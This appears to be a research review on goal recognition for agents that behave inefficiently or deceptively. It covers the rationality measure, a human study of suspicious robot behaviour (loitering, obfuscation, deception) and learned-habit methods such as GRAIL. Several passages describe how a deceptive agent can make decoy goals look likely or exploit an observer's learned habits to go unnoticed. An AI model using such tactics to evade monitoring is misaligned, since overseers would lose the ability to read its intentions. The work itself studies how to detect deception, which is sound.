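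In their zigzag example, the simulated observer assigns goal 3 a probability of 0.9627 when the agent seems to be heading there. The agent then turns towards goal 1. Because this turn is unexpected, the probability of goal 3 falls only to 0.9625. A standard recogniser, with β fixed at 0.1 and equal priors throughout, assigns goal 3 a probability of 0.327 at the same point. When the agent arrives at goal 2, the standard recogniser correctly ranks that goal first.

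Masters and colleagues found another use for the RM. When several things happen at once, their simulated observer remembers the one with the best combination of prominence and relevance. They measure relevance by how well an event continues an efficient plan for some known goal. The observer therefore tends to overlook events that don't fit such a plan. An alarm based on the RM would instead draw attention to behaviour that fits no known goal.

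Stage magic partly inspired this work. In a companion article on what goal recognition can learn from magicians, Masters and colleagues note that AI researchers often assume deception requires an observer who is unsuspecting or cannot see everything. Magicians fool audiences who expect a trick and could, in principle, see how it works. They sometimes give a secret action an innocent reason, such as taking something out of a pocket to disguise putting something in. An action with an obvious purpose does not look wasteful, so a skilled deceiver may never appear erratic.

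### What makes people suspicious

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues tested how human observers respond to different kinds of behaviour. Thirty people watched short videos of agents, which produced 430 valid trials. The agents were warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage scanners, and delivery vehicles that might bring together chemicals that could make a bomb. Participants could mark an agent as suspicious and then stop it, or declare it safe.

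Some agents took an efficient route to a safe goal, and others took an efficient route to a dangerous one. *Loitering* agents approached a dangerous goal efficiently and then moved at random nearby. *Obfuscating* agents kept a safe goal looking about as likely as the dangerous one, and *deceptive* agents made some other destination look at least as likely as the dangerous one. The table gives the averages for each behaviour.

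| Behaviour | Trials marked suspicious | Steps before marking | Steps from nearest dangerous goal when marked | Actions between marking and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Efficient, dangerous goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

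Participants marked loitering and deceptive agents as suspicious almost equally often, but they took about eight steps longer to mark the deceptive ones, which by then were closer to the dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues link the earlier suspicion of loiterers to those agents' efficient first approach. Participants marked loiterers at about the same distance from the goal as agents that never loitered, which supports this explanation and suggests that many participants were reacting to the approach rather than to the aimless movement that followed.

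The efficient approach to a dangerous goal aroused suspicion most often, so people can become suspicious without seeing inefficiency. An agent on such a route has an RM of 1, so an alarm triggered by a low RM would never go off. The participants knew which goals were dangerous, but the RM does not measure danger. Someone wandering around a scanner would get the same score as someone wandering just as wastefully around a charging point.

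Loitering held people's attention. Participants waited an average of 8.2 actions between marking a loiterer and stopping it, about a quarter of the agent's plan. The design of the videos may explain part of this delay, because a loiterer puts off its final approach, which gives the observer more time to wait.

The experiment also made suspicion more likely than it would be in ordinary life, because the researchers had warned participants that some agents might be malicious, and four of the five behaviours involved a dangerous goal. Participants marked 23 per cent of the efficient trips to safe goals as suspicious and stopped 12.6 per cent of them. These false alarms were far more likely in the delivery network than in the hospital. People in preliminary tests had often found the delivery agents' actions hard to interpret, which suggests that human observers, too, can mistake unfamiliar behaviour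 for a threat.

Masters and colleagues did not calculate the RM for their videos, so the study does not show whether a low score predicts human suspicion. They could find out by computing the score at each step and comparing it with the moments when participants pressed the button.

They conclude that when behaviour is non-rational, goal recognition is "only able to flag the problem ...", and they cite Masters and Sardiña's journal paper in support. They are no more optimistic about deliberate deception. Almost any behaviour may prove in hindsight to have been deceptive, and if the deception succeeds, the observer may discover it only after the agent has reached its goal, or never.

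Masters is now trying to do more than flag possible deception. Her two-year fellowship at King's College London is about using AI to identify and counter deceptive behaviour. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2024*, she plans to formalise the methods that magicians, advertisers and military strategists use to deceive people, then build a goal recogniser that draws the conclusions a human would draw. A "behavioural deception filter" would examine how the recogniser reached its conclusion, remove the influence of any manipulation and try to reveal the agent's underlying motive. The filter would look for manipulation instead of wasted effort, so in principle it could also expose an agent that moves efficiently towards a decoy. The Academy hopes that intelligence services could then let a deceiver go on thinking that the deception had worked.

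## Other ways to interpret inefficient behaviour

Masters and Sardina treat wasted effort of any kind as a reason to trust the evidence less. Other researchers point out that inefficient behaviour often has a pattern, which can help identify the goal.

In the three-goal example, suppose the observer has records of the agent's earlier trips. When the agent passed v on its way to the far goal, it circled there nine times out of ten. On its way to the other goals, it did so once in 100 trips. If the observer combines these frequencies with the new formula's probabilities at v, the far goal's probability after the loop rises from 0.016 to 0.59. The self-modulating formula, with γ at 2, raises it only to 0.23 and still ranks the near goal first.

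Without the records, an observer can't learn anything about the destination from the loop, so it is sensible to be less confident. Masters and Sardina's observer needs only a map, the costs and a list of goals. To learn anything more from inefficient behaviour, an observer also has to know something about the agent, such as how it has behaved before or how it makes plans.

### How people read inefficient motion

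People can recognise a goal quickly from a very inefficient movement. Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush showed 30 people a robot arm moving towards one of two goals equally far from its starting point. Participants pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and could not change their answer. Each person saw 14 movements, seven to each goal, ranging from a straight line to a pronounced curve.

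Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, reanalysed the results. Participants tended to respond fastest to the two movements that stayed farthest from the other goal. One of these was a straight line, but the other was the least efficient movement in the set. Participants were slowest when a movement overlapped with one that led to the other goal, and they responded slowly or wrongly to some efficient movements.

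Treger and Kaminka then ran three cost-based formulas on a simulation of the same movements: Ramírez and Geffner's, Vered and colleagues' ratio, and Masters and Sardina's earlier formula for navigation. For each movement, they recorded the point after which the correct goal's probability stayed above 0.5. The three formulas gave identical results, which explained 39 per cent of the variation in people's average response times. For movements to one of the two goals, they explained only 9 per cent.

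The self-modulating formula was not among the three, but with equal priors it would have given the same results. When there are only two goals, the one with a probability above 0.5 is the one ranked first, and the formula does not change the ranking.

Treger and Kaminka think the participants remembered movements from earlier in the experiment and compared new ones with them. Their algorithm does this with a stored set of paths. It joins the observed movement to the nearest point on a stored path, follows an optimal path from there to the goal, and compares the total cost with the optimal cost. An exact match with a stored path gets the top score, even if the path is roundabout. If the movement matches stored paths to both goals, both get the top score, and participants hesitated in such cases. The algorithm explained 69 per cent of the variation in response times, and 80 per cent when Treger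 and Kaminka removed the observed movement from the stored set.

This is suggestive, but it rests on 14 averages from one task. Comparing each person's early and late trials would better test whether they had learned the paths. The results also concern how people recognise goals, and people's methods may not be the best ones. For one of the goals, the cost-based formulas settled on the right answer early for every movement, including those that made people hesitate.

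People also seem to adjust to the individual they are watching. *Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) proposes that observers judge efficiency against a baseline for the particular agent. In its first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's odd way of moving and discounted it when interpreting the agent's actions. In the second, people described superfluous movements in their own words, and whether they explained a movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was in absolute terms. For example, swaying calls for an explanation when someone normally walks straight, but not when they always sway.

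In their 2019 paper on irrational agents, Masters and Sardina raise a similar idea but do not develop it. They suggest that an agent's RM could help to predict how inefficient it will be next time. The observer might then compare its behaviour with a suitably inefficient planner's plans instead of optimal plans. A simple version would divide the agent's current RM by its usual one. If an agent's RM normally fell to about 0.42, the loop in the three-goal example would not reduce the observer's confidence, and the near goal's probability would stay at 0.867.

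But the RM measures only how much effort an agent wastes. Two travellers might both usually score 0.7, one because they sway and the other because they always buy coffee near the same gate. Only the coffee habit could help an observer predict a gate. Deceivers could also exploit a baseline by wandering on every innocent trip, so that the observer learns to ignore wandering.

### Agents that plan badly or forget

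An agent may waste effort because it did not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan up to a randomly chosen limit, then follows the most promising partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit what the agent does next.

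In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, an agent in a maze wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent picks up a key, sets off, then turns back for another. Under Masters and Sardina's approach, this backtracking lowers the RM. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, it is evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because reaching that gem requires a second key, which an agent with limited foresight could easily overlook at first.

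Another agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and can then never reach the gem. No plan that includes this mistake succeeds, so a cost-based formula gives the agent's real goal a probability of zero if any other goal is still within reach. A smaller positive β would not help, because the cost difference is infinite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer can still identify the blue gem as the goal, since its model allows for plans that fail.

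They compared their observer with eight people who judged ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The observer's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that treated mistakes as random slips in single actions. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that people also allow for poor planning.

The method depends on a roughly correct idea of how the agent plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on a task in which agents stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three quarters of the way through the task, the method ranked the right word first in 87 per cent of cases when its assumptions matched how the simulated agent planned. This fell to 43 per cent when the agent used a cruder rule of thumb than the method assumed, partly because such an agent behaves more randomly. On paths from five real people, the figure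 was 73 per cent.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, apply similar reasoning to forgetting. In their simulated maze, an agent must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. Some agents with poor memories go back to check, which looks wasteful to an observer who assumes they remember. Zhu and colleagues can estimate how forgetful an agent is from no more than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to decide whether a user needs a reminder or direct advice. So far the evidence comes only from simulations, in which the observer knows in advance what kind of forgetting to look for.

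### Learning from past behaviour

Sardina also worked on a method that learns from records of behaviour and needs no planner. *Goal Recognition Using Off-The-Shelf Process Mining Techniques* (Polyvyanyy, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses tools that businesses use to reconstruct their procedures from computer logs. For each goal, a program builds a model of the action sequences that have led to it. The recogniser lines up new observations with each model and adds up the actions that do not fit.

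The method adapts the self-modulating formula, with this mismatch in place of the cost difference:

P(g | o) = α × exp(−β × mismatch), where β = 1 / (1 + the lowest mismatch for any goal).

Polyvyanyy and colleagues say that their β follows Masters and Sardina's, but it falls when behaviour is unfamiliar, whether or not the behaviour is inefficient. A shortcut that nobody has taken before therefore lowers the recogniser's confidence, while a detour that agents always make does not.

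Unlike with the RM, confidence can also recover. The mismatch is larger if the agent's latest actions do not fit the model, but this penalty disappears once they fit again. In one worked example, two ill-fitting steps at the end of a path raise the mismatch from 9 to 36. If the next step fitted, the mismatch would return to 9. For the best-fitting goal, that would raise β from 1/37 to 1/10.

In most of their experiments, however, Polyvyanyy and colleagues added 50 to every mismatch, so β could never exceed 1/51. They tested the method on grids, using paths up to 30 per cent longer than the optimum. They call the longer paths irrational, but these paths have an RM of at least 0.77, so the agents wasted far less effort than the looping and zigzagging ones in Masters and Sardina's scenarios.

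Training the recogniser on paths as inefficient as the test paths improved its results only modestly. On a 10-by-10 grid with six goals and half of each path visible, it included the true goal among its answers 95 per cent of the time when both training and test paths were 20 to 30 per cent too long. When the training paths were at most 10 per cent too long, the figure was 90 per cent.

Learning from records can be less accurate than using a good model of the environment when one is available. On a standard block-stacking task with only a tenth of the actions visible, the process-mining method included the true goal 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Ramírez and Geffner's method. With every action visible, the two methods did almost equally well. A later journal article, *Fast and accurate data-driven goal recognition using process mining techniques*, reports accuracy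 comparable to that of methods that require more knowledge.

### GRAIL and learned habits

The GRAIL method of Elhadad and colleagues takes learning from past behaviour further by using demonstrations to train a policy for each candidate goal. A policy is a rule that predicts what the agent will do in any situation. GRAIL then picks the goal whose policy best predicts the observed actions. The simplest version trains each policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly. Two others train the policy against a second program whose task is to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the real agent's.

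Elhadad and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but this person always goes north first, to walk through a park. If they set off east, a cost-based recogniser rates both destinations as equally likely. GRAIL has learned the habit, so it rates the workplace as more likely.

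Nobody in this example wastes any effort, so the RM is 1 throughout and the self-modulating formula has nothing to correct. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the choice between equally good plans is a wider problem for recognisers. In their example, a leading recogniser was given half the actions from each of five different plans for the same stack of blocks, and identified the goal only once.

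In a grid version of the park example, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40 per cent of the path. A Q-learning baseline, which learns efficient behaviour by trial and error, did no better than chance. But the simulated agent never broke its habit. If a real person took the park route on only 80 per cent of trips to the shop, and always set off east for work, there would be an 83 per cent chance that they were going to work when they set off east.

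Elhadad and colleagues also tested GRAIL on inefficient paths, which they made by inserting about-turns before every action. They trained it on seven paths per goal and tested it on three. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a recogniser's answers are right with how many of the true goals it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Goals | Share of path observed | Q-learning baseline | Simplest GRAIL |
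|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |

GRAIL brings no gain when there are two goals and little to observe. Its advantage is largest with six goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, though scores in that setting varied widely between runs. On efficient paths, its simplest version scored below the baseline in all nine settings. With six goals, one of the more complex versions beat the baseline on both kinds of path.

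The inserted turns are a poor test of whether inefficient behaviour can reveal an agent's goal, because the agent makes them whatever its goal is. GRAIL learns to discount them. The baseline scores each action separately, so turns that no efficient agent would make can obscure the useful steps. A formula that compares total costs would rank the goals almost the same with or without the turns.

The self-modulating formula might therefore have done well on these paths, but Elhadad and colleagues did not test it. They compared GRAIL only with the Q-learning method and, on a simulated robot arm, with another recogniser that learns by trial and error. A useful comparison would include both agents whose detours depend on their goal and agents whose detours do not.

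GRAIL needs demonstrations for every goal, with seven each in the grid and 150 each for the robot arm. Adding a goal means training another policy. The grid measured only 9 by 9 cells, with at most six goals, and the environment never changed. GRAIL also always chooses a goal from its list, even if the agent's behaviour resembles none of the demonstrations. Elhadad and colleagues suggest that calibrated probabilities would better show how uncertain each answer is.

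### Familiar and unfamiliar agents

The better approach depends on how well the observer knows the agent. A home-help robot that has watched the same person for months can learn that they always open the fridge before making tea. If it lowered its confidence each time they did this, it would ignore useful evidence. A security system that sees a passenger for the first time has no such history, so it has good reason to become less confident if the passenger wanders.

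Many cases fall in between. An airport may have no data on a particular passenger's habits, but it has data on thousands of others walking to each gate, from which a recogniser could learn which detours are common. Polyvyanyy and colleagues' β suits this situation because it lets the recogniser use familiar patterns and become less confident when behaviour matches none of them.

Learned habits can also mislead an observer. If the person in the park example knew someone was watching, they could hide a trip to the shop by setting off east, and GRAIL would favour the workplace.
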